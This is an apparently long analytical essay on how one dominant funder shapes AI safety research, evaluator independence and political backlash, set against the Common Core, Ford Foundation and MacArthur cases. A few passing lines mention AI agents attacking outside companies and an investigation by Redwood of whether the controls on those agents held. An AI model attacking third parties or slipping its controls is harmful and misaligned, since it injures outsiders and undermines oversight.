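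This study did not test funding directly, though. A school district with a large Gates grant, such as Memphis with its $90 million, would presumably count as a government body. The researchers also left out statements of opposition, because these were rare, and did not code the question-and-answer sessions. Both choices could make agreement look more complete than it was.

Frederick Hess of the American Enterprise Institute was an exception. In September 2009, he told a hearing that value-added scores were imprecise and covered only a minority of teachers, and he opposed prescribing them from Washington. Galey-Horn and colleagues found no other witness who discussed uncertainty at such length. The foundations funded Hess's employer, so their funding did not prevent dissent in his case.

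The foundations probably did more to select and amplify supporters than to convert opponents. Either way, lawmakers would have seen much the same apparent consensus. To know how much experts agreed, lawmakers would have needed to hear from people the foundations had not chosen to fund.

Reckhow complains that foundations are not open enough about their role. She doesn't object to their engaging in advocacy, and she told Kappan that she had seen no evidence of a profit motive. A newspaper can disclose a foundation's funding and still report critically on it. Education Week (2013), which published Sawchuk's article, discloses that it receives Gates money and says it keeps sole control of its coverage. It also reported complaints that the foundation's research summaries had played down inconvenient findings.

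### The independence of AI assessors

AI companies test their own models, but critics have good reason to want outsiders to check the results. Two of the best-known outside assessors are METR, a nonprofit that tests what leading models can do, and Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI.

Coefficient Giving publicly names Redwood as a grantee and considers Redwood's work on controlling AI systems among the most promising ways to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Stan says Redwood runs on a $36 million Coefficient grant, which is about half of the two-year total of more than $70 million.

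METR's funding is more mixed. In 2025 it said it had not accepted payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though some had given it free access to models and computing credits. It said its largest source of money so far was the Audacious Project, through which donors jointly fund large projects.

In September 2026 Kevin Bass (2026) accused METR of depending on Anthropic's success. He argued in a social media post that Good Ventures has most of its portfolio in Anthropic shares and funds many of the organisations around METR, so METR can't risk damaging Anthropic. "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll," he wrote. Three days later Crozier (2026) made a related charge in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

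"Payroll" is the wrong word if METR's own account is accurate, but the rest of the argument doesn't assume that anyone is dishonest. If a drug company funded the institute that tested its drugs, people would reasonably worry even if the drugs were good and the scientists honest. Whether that worry applies here depends on three links.

#### Does the donor hold the shares?

Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic is good reason to think the link exists. Its size is uncertain, and Bass's figures are his own. Coefficient's policy of giving away shares in AI start-ups reduces the conflict of interest from the investments it covers, but it may not cover Moskovitz's older personal investments.

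The next group of donors will have a clearer conflict of interest. The shares that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away were worth $112 billion at the public offering price, according to the Associated Press. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so for now they can't reduce their financial exposure to the company. A co-founder who paid for an assessment of Anthropic would be funding a judgement of their own work that could also affect their wealth.

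#### Does the donor steer the assessor?

Bass infers influence from incentives, but incentives alone can't show that a donor has changed a finding. Coefficient also has reason to want honest assessments, since its grants would have failed if Anthropic's models were dangerous and nobody told it.

A funder can also influence assessments more subtly, through the choice of assessor. Redwood specialises in controlling AI systems, so it will naturally ask whether a company's controls worked. Someone who thinks companies should not build such advanced systems at all might ask why the company was running them. Because Coefficient funds Redwood on a large scale, the question about controls is more likely to get a thorough answer.

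Companies also have influence over the organizations that assess them. OpenAI chose who would investigate its agents, and METR needs access to models, which companies can withhold. A company that disliked an assessor's last report could refuse to cooperate on the next one. Assessors would therefore have a reason to be cautious even if all their money came from donors who owned no shares in AI companies.

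#### Would a bad report cost the assessor money?

A bad report could reduce an assessor's income by lowering the donor's wealth. Suppose an assessor gets 60 percent of its budget from one donor, who has half of their wealth in the company under review. The report makes the company's shares fall by 10 percent, and the donor cuts all grants in line with the loss. The assessor loses

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 3 percent of its budget.

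If the donor is angry enough to stop funding the assessor, the assessor loses 60 percent of its funding. That is 20 times what it would lose in this example from a 10 percent fall in the share price, and few reports would move the price of such a large company that much. Bass's argument is stronger for a collapse of Anthropic, which could hurt many grantees at once, but a single evaluation is unlikely to cause one.

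The direction of the pressure is also unclear. OpenAI competes with Anthropic, so a donor with Anthropic shares might gain from a harsh report on OpenAI. But bad news about one company could lower the value of the whole industry. And a donor who worries about AI might respond to an alarming report by giving more, whichever company it concerned.

Bass also claims that the same network profits from exaggerating the dangers of AI. Assessors could exaggerate the dangers of AI in general and still go easy on Anthropic. To test for this leniency, researchers could remove the names from assessors' reports on several companies and ask outside experts to judge how serious each finding is. If the published conclusions were consistently milder for Anthropic than for other companies with equally serious findings, that would support Bass's charge.

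#### Safeguards

Coefficient has occasionally offered to match other donors' grants dollar for dollar, which gives its grantees a reason to find more funders. It also says it usually advises donors on their own giving instead of pooling their money under its control. METR refuses payment from companies, which removes the most direct conflict of interest. Long grants also help, because an assessor with two years of guaranteed money has less to fear from one unwelcome report.

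None of these fully resolves the doubts of an outsider who can't see the terms of a grant. An assessor could publish each funder's share of its budget and its own right to publish without approval. Before testing begins, it could also publish which results it would count as a failure. These steps would also protect an honest assessor from a false accusation.

### What five reports from one funder are worth

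Suppose five groups with the same main funder each report that a new model's safeguards work. Together, their reports are weaker evidence than five independent findings would be, but usually stronger evidence than a single finding.

The right number depends on how far the groups would make the same mistakes. Let n be the number of equally reliable reports and ρ the correlation between their errors, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The reports are then worth

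n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose the reader starts out thinking the safeguards are as likely to work as to fail, and one report doubles the odds that they work, which raises the chance to 67 percent. The table shows what five reports do, with invented correlations.

| What the five groups share | ρ | Worth in independent reports | Chance that the safeguards work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 5.0 | 97% |
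| A funder | 0.1 | 3.6 | 92% |
| A funder and methods | 0.3 | 2.3 | 83% |
| A funder, methods and data | 0.6 | 1.5 | 73% |
| A funder, methods, data and staff | 0.9 | 1.1 | 68% |

Sharing a funder does relatively little harm here because groups that collect their own data in their own way can still catch one another's mistakes. The harm would be much greater if the funder had picked the groups for their conclusions, or if groups with unfavourable results had not reported them.

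Shared methods and data are common in AI safety for good reasons. Cybench, a hacking test that Coefficient paid for, lets people compare models fairly, but if it omits an important kind of attack, every assessor who relies on it will miss that attack too. The British government and the 2025 International AI Safety Report have both cited figures from Epoch AI, another Coefficient grantee. Staff also overlap, since people trained at MATS now work across the field. A careful reader would therefore check where each report's measurements came from as well as who paid for it.

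Disagreement within a funder's network also deserves attention. Hess, at a think tank with foundation funding, expressed doubts about value-added scores, and lawmakers learned more from those doubts than they would have from another endorsement from the same network.

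## Political backlash against funders

Doubts about a funder's motives do little damage when they appear only in essays and blog posts. They become backlash when legislators, officials, unions or companies organise against the funder or the groups it supports.

Backlash has at least four possible causes. Opponents may object to one donor having so much influence, whatever the donor believes. They may object to secrecy, or to a partisan lean in the donor's grants. The funded work may also threaten the income or power of an organised interest, such as an industry or a union. Most opponents voice several complaints at once, and a company that stands to lose money has good reason to talk about secrecy rather than its own losses.

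What would satisfy a funder's opponents depends on their objection. Adding donors would address a complaint about concentration, and publishing a list of grants would address one about secrecy. But a company that fears regulation will be satisfied only when the funder stops supporting regulation.

### Early inquiries in Congress

In April 1914, National Guardsmen and company guards attacked a camp of striking coal miners at Ludlow, Colorado. About 20 people died, 11 of them children. The Rockefeller family controlled the mining company. A few months later the Rockefeller Foundation, then barely a year old, hired William Lyon Mackenzie King, a former Canadian labour minister, to study industrial relations. King also advised John D. Rockefeller Jr. on how to handle the trouble in Colorado.

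Frank Walsh, a labour lawyer, chaired the US Commission on Industrial Relations, which Congress had set up to study labour conflicts. He thought the Rockefeller family was using a charity to protect its company, and in 1915 he questioned Rockefeller about it in public hearings. The commission's staff report, which Walsh and the union members endorsed, asked Congress to make large foundations obtain a federal charter that would cap their funds and open their books to inspection. Congress did not act, but the Rockefeller Foundation stopped running its own research on labour, concentrated on medicine and public health, and later paid for social science mostly through universities and independent councils.

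Walsh had a reasonable point, because King was studying labour relations for a charity while advising its founding family on a labour dispute. Publishing King's salary would not have removed that conflict of interest. King's case is the closest precedent for the complaint that Good Ventures pays people to judge an industry in which Dustin Moskovitz has invested.

Fear of communism prompted the next inquiries. In 1950 a jury convicted Alger Hiss, a former president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, of lying about his dealings with a Soviet agent. In 1952 Eugene Cox, a Georgia Democrat, led a House committee that sent foundations a long questionnaire about subversion. The committee found little subversion and recommended fuller public reporting.

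B. Carroll Reece, a Tennessee Republican who had sat on Cox's committee, thought it had been too lenient and secured a second inquiry. In 1954 he heard mostly from critics of the foundations, then closed the hearings before most of the foundations could testify. His majority report accused the large foundations and the research councils they funded of forming an "interlock" that pushed the social sciences towards collectivism. Two of the committee's five members refused to sign it.

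Neither inquiry produced a law, but the Rockefeller Foundation stopped funding Alfred Kinsey's research on sexual behaviour in 1954, while Reece was attacking it. Reece attacked several foundations that had their own boards and money. He treated them as one power because their trustees knew one another and the foundations funded the same councils.

### The Tax Reform Act of 1969

Wright Patman, a Texas Democrat, spent most of the 1960s attacking foundations as tax shelters. Some rich families gave company shares to a foundation, took the tax deduction and kept control of the company. A 1965 Treasury study found that most foundations behaved well but a minority abused the rules.

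Congress acted only after the Ford Foundation, the largest in the country, had angered many politicians with three sets of grants:

- **Voter registration.** In 1967 Ford gave $175,000 to the Cleveland chapter of the Congress of Racial Equality, a civil rights group, which spent part of it on registering black voters. That autumn Cleveland elected Carl Stokes, the first black mayor of a major American city.
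- **Schools.** Ford helped to plan an experiment that gave residents of Ocean Hill-Brownsville, a district in Brooklyn, more control of their schools. The local board tried to remove some teachers, and the teachers' union responded with strikes across New York City in 1968.
- **Political staff.** After the murder of Senator Robert Kennedy in 1968, Ford gave eight of his aides travel and study grants worth $131,000 in total.

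Other donors added to the anger. John Rooney, a congressman from Brooklyn, told the House Ways and Means Committee that a rival had used a foundation to win votes in his district.

The Act set these rules for private foundations, meaning those that get their money from one or a few donors:

- They pay a tax on their net investment income, originally 4 percent and now 1.39 percent.
- They must give away a minimum amount each year, which Congress later settled at about 5 percent of their assets.
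- They may not do business with their donors, managers or those people's families, apart from a few exceptions such as reasonable pay.
- A foundation and its insiders together may generally own no more than 20 percent of a company's voting shares.
- They may not spend money on lobbying or on elections.
- They may fund voter registration only through a nonpartisan group that works in at least five states and gets no more than 25 percent of its support from any one exempt organisation.
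- They need the tax authorities' advance approval of how they choose individuals for travel and study grants.
- They must report their grants and finances publicly each year.

Foundations can still publish nonpartisan research and give general support to charities that do some lobbying. The Senate Finance Committee wanted to make every foundation close after 40 years, but the full Senate rejected the proposal.

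Congress wrote the rules on self-dealing, company shares and payout in response to Patman's complaints about tax avoidance, and the limits on voter registration and grants to individuals in response to the Ford Foundation's political activities. Every private foundation has had to obey both sets of rules ever since, including thousands that had never funded anything controversial. In *Gilded Giving 2026*, Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2026) found that the 144 American foundations with more than $1 billion paid out a median of 5.1 percent in 2024, so the legal minimum of 5 percent still largely determines how much they give.

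The 25 percent rule limits how much a grantee can depend on one foundation. Congress passed it because it feared what a single foundation could do with a voter drive. No such limit applies to AI policy research, but Congress still sees foundation taxes as a way to apply pressure. In 2025 the House voted to raise the investment tax to 10 percent for foundations with at least $5 billion in assets, which would have included Good Ventures. The Senate later dropped the increase.

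### Common Core

Common Core is a set of standards for what American pupils should know in mathematics and English at each stage of school. Associations of state governors and school chiefs sponsored it. Two of its advocates asked Bill Gates for money in 2008. The Washington Post reported in 2014 that his foundation had spent more than $200 million on developing and promoting the standards. The recipients of the money included both national teachers' unions, the US Chamber of Commerce, and think tanks on the left and the right.

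The final Common Core standards came out in June 2010. States could improve their chances of winning federal Race to the Top grants by adopting them within about two months. Many state budgets were in trouble after the financial crisis, and after about two years 45 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the standards.

Opposition grew once the Common Core standards reached classrooms. Conservatives objected to what they saw as a national curriculum, which they called "Obamacore". On the left, teachers and parents objected to the new tests, especially where states used the scores to judge teachers. Indiana, Oklahoma and South Carolina repealed the standards in 2014, and in 2015 about a fifth of eligible pupils in New York State refused the tests. Late that year, Congress barred federal officials from pressing states to adopt any particular standards.

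Public support for the Common Core standards fell from 65 percent in 2013 to 53 percent in 2014 in an annual poll by the journal Education Next. Support among teachers fell from 76 to 46 percent. When the pollsters described the standards in 2014 without naming them, 68 percent of the public supported them, so the name had become less popular than the standards. Most states kept much of the content, often under a new title.

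The Gates Foundation's funding helps explain why most states adopted the standards before the public had heard of them. The foundation paid for the drafting, the advocacy and many of the groups that might otherwise have argued about the plan. But funding potential opponents did not keep their support. The American Federation of Teachers, one of the two unions, stopped taking Gates money for its innovation fund in 2014 after members complained.

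But a dominant funder was only part of the problem. Teachers whose jobs depended on the tests would have objected no matter who paid for the standards, and conservatives had fought national standards in the 1990s, long before Gates got involved.

### AI funders attract attention, 2023 to 2025

The first wave of criticism of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), AI safety's main funder, came largely from people who wanted more AI regulation. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described the Horizon fellows in Congress and the think tanks that Open Philanthropy had funded. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared the network would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought a licensing system would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, since few other companies could comply.

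The funder had links to both companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the funder's AI policy grants, sat on Anthropic's board. The funder's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. His spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies most and leave smaller ones alone. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June, which is some evidence against the idea that the network was lobbying for Anthropic.

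The complaint about secrecy was stronger. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, suspected that paying fellows through Horizon was a way to hide where the money came from. He compared it to a pro-Israel lobby funding foreign policy staff through a separate foundation. When Jeff Alstott of RAND circulated his plan for licensing AI, he asked recipients to keep it "off the public internet". RAND said he asked because the plan wasn't final, but the request made the network look worse.

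Members of Congress took up part of the criticism within two months. On 14 December 2023, three Democrats and three Republicans on the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology about its new AI Safety Institute (Office of Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence*, 2023). According to COSSA's *Congressional Leaders Seek Clarity and Commitment in NIST AI Safety Research Funding*, they worried about how the institute would award research money, and that the field's findings were self-referential and faced too little rigorous critique. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) connected the letter to RAND, which had advised on President Biden's executive order on AI.

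These six members had no obvious financial reason to attack the field, and a wider range of funders might well have addressed their concern. They asked for competition and better evidence, which are normal things to ask of a young science.

Later letters were more partisan. In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign groups had broken the law requiring people who do political work for foreign interests to register. His main example, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, was the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit that had lobbied federal officials and co-hosted a conference in San Francisco. Cruz objected to its nationality and to its aims, which he said would hamstring American AI, so having more donors would not have resolved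 either objection.

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, took up the attack. They separately suggested that some safety groups were secretly serving themselves or billionaires. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that the groups called this an attempt to intimidate critics.

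The following month Sacks accused a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of spending $1 billion to turn Americans against AI. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces the figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who maps organisations that warn about AI. Weiss-Blatt called Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest donor. She also named the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until it collapsed in 2022 and later went to prison for fraud.

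Sacks's evidence was a poll in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The poll doesn't show that donors caused the gap, because the two countries differ in many other ways, including how freely people criticise technology. A better test would be whether American opinion changed when the funding did. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people feared cheating, bias and job losses, not the extinction that worried the billionaires. If he is right, that mismatch makes it less likely that donors shaped public opinion.

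### The campaign of September 2026

The Trump administration's record on AI risk was mixed by 2026. In 2025 it removed the word "safety" from the AI Safety Institute's name, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of regulation in the guise of national security. Less than a year later, it assigned the same office to review advanced models, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes.

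Republicans in Congress were meanwhile looking into nonprofits more generally. In July 2026 the House Ways and Means Committee, which had started the 1969 Act, demanded records from The People's Forum, a New York activist group, including its communications with Neville Roy Singham, a left-wing technology millionaire based in China (Sundaram, 2026, *The People's Forum, NYC-based activist group, hit with House subpoena*). The same month, Representative Lance Gooden of Texas asked the Justice Department to investigate "foreign-linked nonprofits" and opaque funding in AI policy (Office of Lance Gooden, *Gooden Calls for DOJ Probe into Foreign Influence of U.S. AI Policy*). In September the Ways and Means chairman, Jason Smith, joined a request for the tax authorities to investigate groups that oppose data centres (Nomani and Mizell, 2026, *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers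 race*).

The attack on effective altruism itself came after Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September that he was resigning from Anthropic. He made the announcement in a series of posts warning about AI, which drew 173 million views. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI backed the idea of pacing AI development, and many lawmakers called for regulation.

Within a week the administration was blaming effective altruists. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that a Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as "a hoax". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, traced the push for AI safety to an ideology he called "pretty dystopian". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused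 the movement of trying to "strong arm" the military. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) also describes officials casting effective altruists as the enemy.

On 15 September, Fox News singled out the funder in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026), which introduced Moskovitz as a Democratic megadonor and mentioned Coefficient's plans to spend $1 billion on AI. The partisan charge had some basis, since 70 percent of effective altruists placed themselves on the left in a 2024 survey that Forlini cites.

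A week later, a memo against effective altruism circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, report that an outside political adviser to Trump wrote it. The adviser accused the movement of ranking "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", a reference to its interest in animal welfare.

The memo's main target was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who it said had helped build the movement's network. It mentioned Karnofsky's philanthropy mostly as a family connection. Amodei denies being an effective altruist, but he was already in conflict with the administration, and people close to Trump told Curi and Caputo that his politics and his focus on safety made him an easy target. Much of the September campaign was therefore directed at one company and one idea, and the dominant funder was used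 as supporting evidence.

The campaign did not stop the push for regulation. On 16 September, a group of House members from both parties asked their leaders to act on AI before "true catastrophes occur", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). In a Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The public now shares more of the donors' fears, which weakens the argument Adelstein made a year earlier. However, Coxon's posts and AI agents' attacks on outside companies explain this change at least as well as grants do.

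### Who amplified the attacks

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks. Johnston isn't neutral, since he runs the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. He sorted the accounts' posts into nine themes, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or criticising METR. Posts on every theme increased sharply just after Coxon resigned.

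Johnston concluded that much of the activity came from accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and political groups working for it. He named several:

- Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections)
- Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm whose founders are among Leading the Future's main donors
- Innovation Council Action, an advocacy group that supports Trump's AI policy
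- Alliance for the Future, which opposes AI regulation and does not disclose its donors
- *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts

He also found heavy posting by people with no known industry ties, including Brian Roemmele, a technology commentator, and Mike Adams, who calls himself the Health Ranger. A few were on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, who dismisses fears about AI as industry hype.

This is good evidence that people with money at stake took part, but it can't show how much of the backlash they caused. Johnston chose accounts because they were making these attacks, so his sample can't be used to estimate what share of all the criticism came from industry. Many people reacting separately to the same news would also produce a sudden rise in every theme. A tie to a company isn't proof that the company paid for a post.

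Better evidence of payment comes from other campaigns earlier in the year. *The Influence Machine* reports that Build American AI, a nonprofit that Leading the Future funds, paid for influencer posts that would not have shown viewers who was paying. In January, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) reported suspiciously similar posts from more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to keep China from getting advanced chips.

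Innovation Council Action's role is especially uncertain. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, launched it in March 2026 with a claimed $100 million and Sacks's endorsement. It doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders can't tell how much of its money comes from AI companies. Almost three months later, Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no record of election spending or of advertising on Meta or Google, and the group's YouTube video had 15 views. The group did have an active X account, where Johnston found it. It could have helped spread the September attacks cheaply, but there is no sign that it spent anything like $100 million on them.

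Transformer also has a stake in this dispute because Coefficient helps fund its publisher, but the newsletter's findings on spending come from public filings that anyone can check.

### From October to the midterm elections

Leading the Future was weakening while the attacks spread. It had started with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the group received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million gift after protests from OpenAI's staff, and Conway regretted giving. By mid-October the group had spent $28.4 million, including $200,000 to support Representative Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act.

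Both sides of the AI policy debate were well funded in the midterms, so Republicans who call the safety side a well-funded campaign are right about the money. According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), super PACs that favour stricter rules spent $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million by those on the industry's side. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind one network of pro-regulation super PACs.

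The candidates Leading the Future backed lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. The Democrats Public First backed won, and most of its Republicans lost. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so the national swing probably explains these results better than AI money does. But the safety side's allies are now mostly Democrats, which may make it harder to answer the charge that it favors one party.

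The administration's policy also kept shifting. In October a new federal Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting, asked for a report on AI's risks, and assigned Emil Michael to set up incident reporting. A month earlier, Michael had called the movement's ideology dystopian.

Critics on the left also joined in. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued that rich people in Silicon Valley had embraced effective altruism because it justified their hoarding of wealth. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) complained that effective altruists give a growing share of their money to one another. It also criticised Manifund for hiring Caroline Ellison, who went to prison for her part in the FTX fraud. Neither magazine has an obvious financial interest in weak AI rules.

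Leaders of the effective altruism movement have tried to explain themselves. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misread them, and that the scrutiny is a chance to open up. The philosopher Peter Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, cites a report in The Economist that most people who know the movement's principles support them. Those people may be unusually sympathetic, so this is weak evidence of how everyone else received the attacks.

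Senator Richard Blumenthal, who favours licensing advanced AI, is about to take over as chair of the Senate's main investigations subcommittee. In a letter dated 11 November, he promised to examine what companies received for their donations to the president's projects (Blumenthal, 2026). AI safety donors have less to fear from him than from his Republican colleagues, but they remain exposed to the tax authorities and the Justice Department, which answer to Trump. By early December, none of the letters or attacks seemed to have led to a law or a penalty against an AI safety funder.

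### Would more funders have prevented it?

If concentration is the main cause of backlash, fields with a dominant funder should suffer it more than fields without one.

| Field or episode | One dominant funder? | Organised interest with something to lose | Political reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioethics | No, a few foundations | Doctors, who had largely left the subject vacant | Little |
| Law and economics | Yes, Olin | Few, since many businesses welcomed the ideas | Criticism, mainly from legal scholars |
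| Social science, 1952 to 1954 | No, several large foundations | None obvious | Two House inquiries, no law |
| Ford's grants, 1967 to 1969 | Yes | Sitting politicians and a teachers' union | New rules for every private foundation |
| Common Core | Yes, Gates | Teachers facing test-based evaluation | Repeal in some states and a federal ban on pressure |
| Climate policy | No | Fossil fuel companies | Well-funded opposition and a failed bill |
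| AI safety policy | Yes, Coefficient | AI companies and their investors | National campaign, no penalties so far |

In these cases, backlash followed harm to an organised interest more closely than it followed concentrated funding. Law and economics had one dominant funder for decades without a comparable revolt. Climate policy had many funders, and its opponents still raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Reece's inquiry is the main exception, since no industry stood to gain from it, but it didn't take a dominant funder to provoke it either. Seven cases chosen for their fame can't settle which explanation is right, and how some of them are labelled is debatable.

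The timing of the attacks in the AI case supports the same conclusion. Coefficient's share of AI safety funding fell from about 72 percent in 2025 to about 54 percent in 2026, but the attacks grew much worse, peaking when regulation suddenly looked possible. Total funding also rose a great deal in that period, so anyone who didn't calculate the shares probably missed the fall in concentration.

Opponents can also portray many donors as one. Weiss-Blatt listed four large donors and hundreds of organisations and called the result a "top down" movement. Reece did much the same with his claim of an interlock. Sacks could have used the same phrase about six effective altruists with separate fortunes who had each provided a sixth of the funding.

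RAND is a useful test because Coefficient provides only a small part of its income. In September, Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacked METR partly for working with RAND, which it criticized for getting more than half of its funding from the federal government. RAND's independence from billionaires left it open to the accusation that it depended on the government. Climate scientists had the same experience. In 2005 Joe Barton, the Texas Republican who chaired the House energy committee, demanded data and funding records from Michael Mann and two colleagues, whose work on past temperatures had relied largely on public grants.

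Spreading a field's funding across more donors may do little to prevent political attacks if the field also threatens an industry. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an industry facing regulation has an 80 percent chance of attacking the field's funders, and a dominant funder independently has a 30 percent chance of provoking an attack. The chance of at least one attack is then 1 − (0.2 × 0.7), or 86 percent. Spreading the money widely would lower it only to 80 percent. In a field that threatens no industry, the same change would lower the chance from 30 percent to zero. AI safety policy resembles the first case more than the second.

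More funders might still have helped with the critics who had no money at stake. The House Science Committee would have found it harder to complain about self-referential research if several unconnected donors had paid for it. The remedy for Skaggs's suspicion about Horizon was disclosure, which is much easier than finding new donors. Raji wanted attention for present harms, so she would gain only from funders with different priorities. Jacobin objects to money circulating among effective altruists, and more donors from the same movement would make that worse.

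Political variety among donors may matter more than their number. Fox News could accurately call Moskovitz a Democratic megadonor. Critics would find it harder to present AI safety as a left-wing project if recognisably conservative donors paid for a good part of it. Even so, political variety may not prevent resentment. Leading the Future gave to both parties, and according to Transformer, the White House resented its support for Democrats.

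Concentrated funding probably affects how much damage a political attack does more than whether one occurs. American research on gun injuries is an example, although its dominant funder was a government agency. In 1996, after lobbying by the National Rifle Association, Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using its injury-prevention money to promote gun control. Congress also took $2.6 million from the agency's budget, the amount it had spent on gun research the year before. The agency largely abandoned the subject, and Congress did not give it dedicated money for such research again until the 2020 budget. Opponents needed to defeat only one funder. In AI safety, a tax penalty or investigation that made Good Ventures stop giving would remove about half of the field's funding.

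## Dependence on one funder and what happens when it leaves

Funder exit is a funder's withdrawal from a field, either by choice or because the funder collapses. Besides political pressure, a funder might leave because a new president prefers other causes, the board loses patience with slow results, or the money runs out.

When a field depends heavily on one foundation, a single board's decision to leave can disrupt the whole field. Suppose a field gets 45 percent of its money from foundations that each have a 5 percent chance of leaving in any year. If one foundation supplies the whole 45 percent, the field has a 5 percent chance each year of losing all of it. If nine foundations supply 5 percent each and decide independently, there is about a 37 percent chance each year that at least one leaves, but almost no chance that all nine do. The average loss is the same in both cases, but the remaining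 funders could cover a 5 percent loss by giving about 5 percent more, while a 45 percent loss would require them to give 82 percent more.

The MacArthur Foundation's departure from nuclear security is the best-documented recent case of a funder leaving a field. MacArthur's share of that field's funding was close to the funder's share in this example.

### What MacArthur built

MacArthur started its programme on international peace and security in 1984. Few young people were entering the field after the Vietnam War, and Jerome Wiesner, a board member, wanted graduate students and new researchers who would ask "rude questions", as Benedict, Platz and Schlater recount in *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking*. The foundation paid for university fellowships and for individual projects by journalists, activists and independent analysts. It gave Harvard's Belfer Center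 some of its first funding and supported a tiny programme at Stanford that became one of the field's main centres.

MacArthur shares credit for the Nunn-Lugar programme, its greatest policy success, through which the United States paid to dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons. MacArthur had funded several of the experts who developed the idea of cooperative security, and it and other funders helped pay for meetings where those experts discussed the idea with Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Kennette Benedict, who ran the foundation's programme from 1991, dates one of these meetings to around 1992, but Congress had already passed the law in late 1991, so she may have misremembered the order of events.

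MacArthur became dominant partly because other foundations left. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) reports that 75 foundations made grants in international security in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. Ford and the W. Alton Jones Foundation later withdrew too. The Hewlett Foundation ran a nuclear programme from 2008 to 2014. It did not say at the start when the programme would end, according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015).

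Joan Rohlfing of the Nuclear Threat Initiative reported MacArthur's own estimate that it supplied about 45 percent of philanthropic funding for civil society groups working on nuclear issues. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) gives a lower figure of 32 percent, or about $15 million of $47 million a year. Much of the gap may come from different ways of averaging the same grants. Toma spread them over 2014 to 2020, while Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* reports about $20 million a year since 2015, which would be 43 percent of Toma's total.

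Toma called MacArthur a "keystone" because it also supported a number of organisations that had few other major funders.

### Why MacArthur left

In 2015 MacArthur made nuclear weapons one of its "Big Bets", which were large, time-limited programmes. It wanted a more stable system of international nuclear rules by 2025. It also wanted countries to commit by 2030 to negotiating an agreement on highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials that can fuel a bomb. Its long-term aim was to end production of these materials and eliminate the stockpiles.

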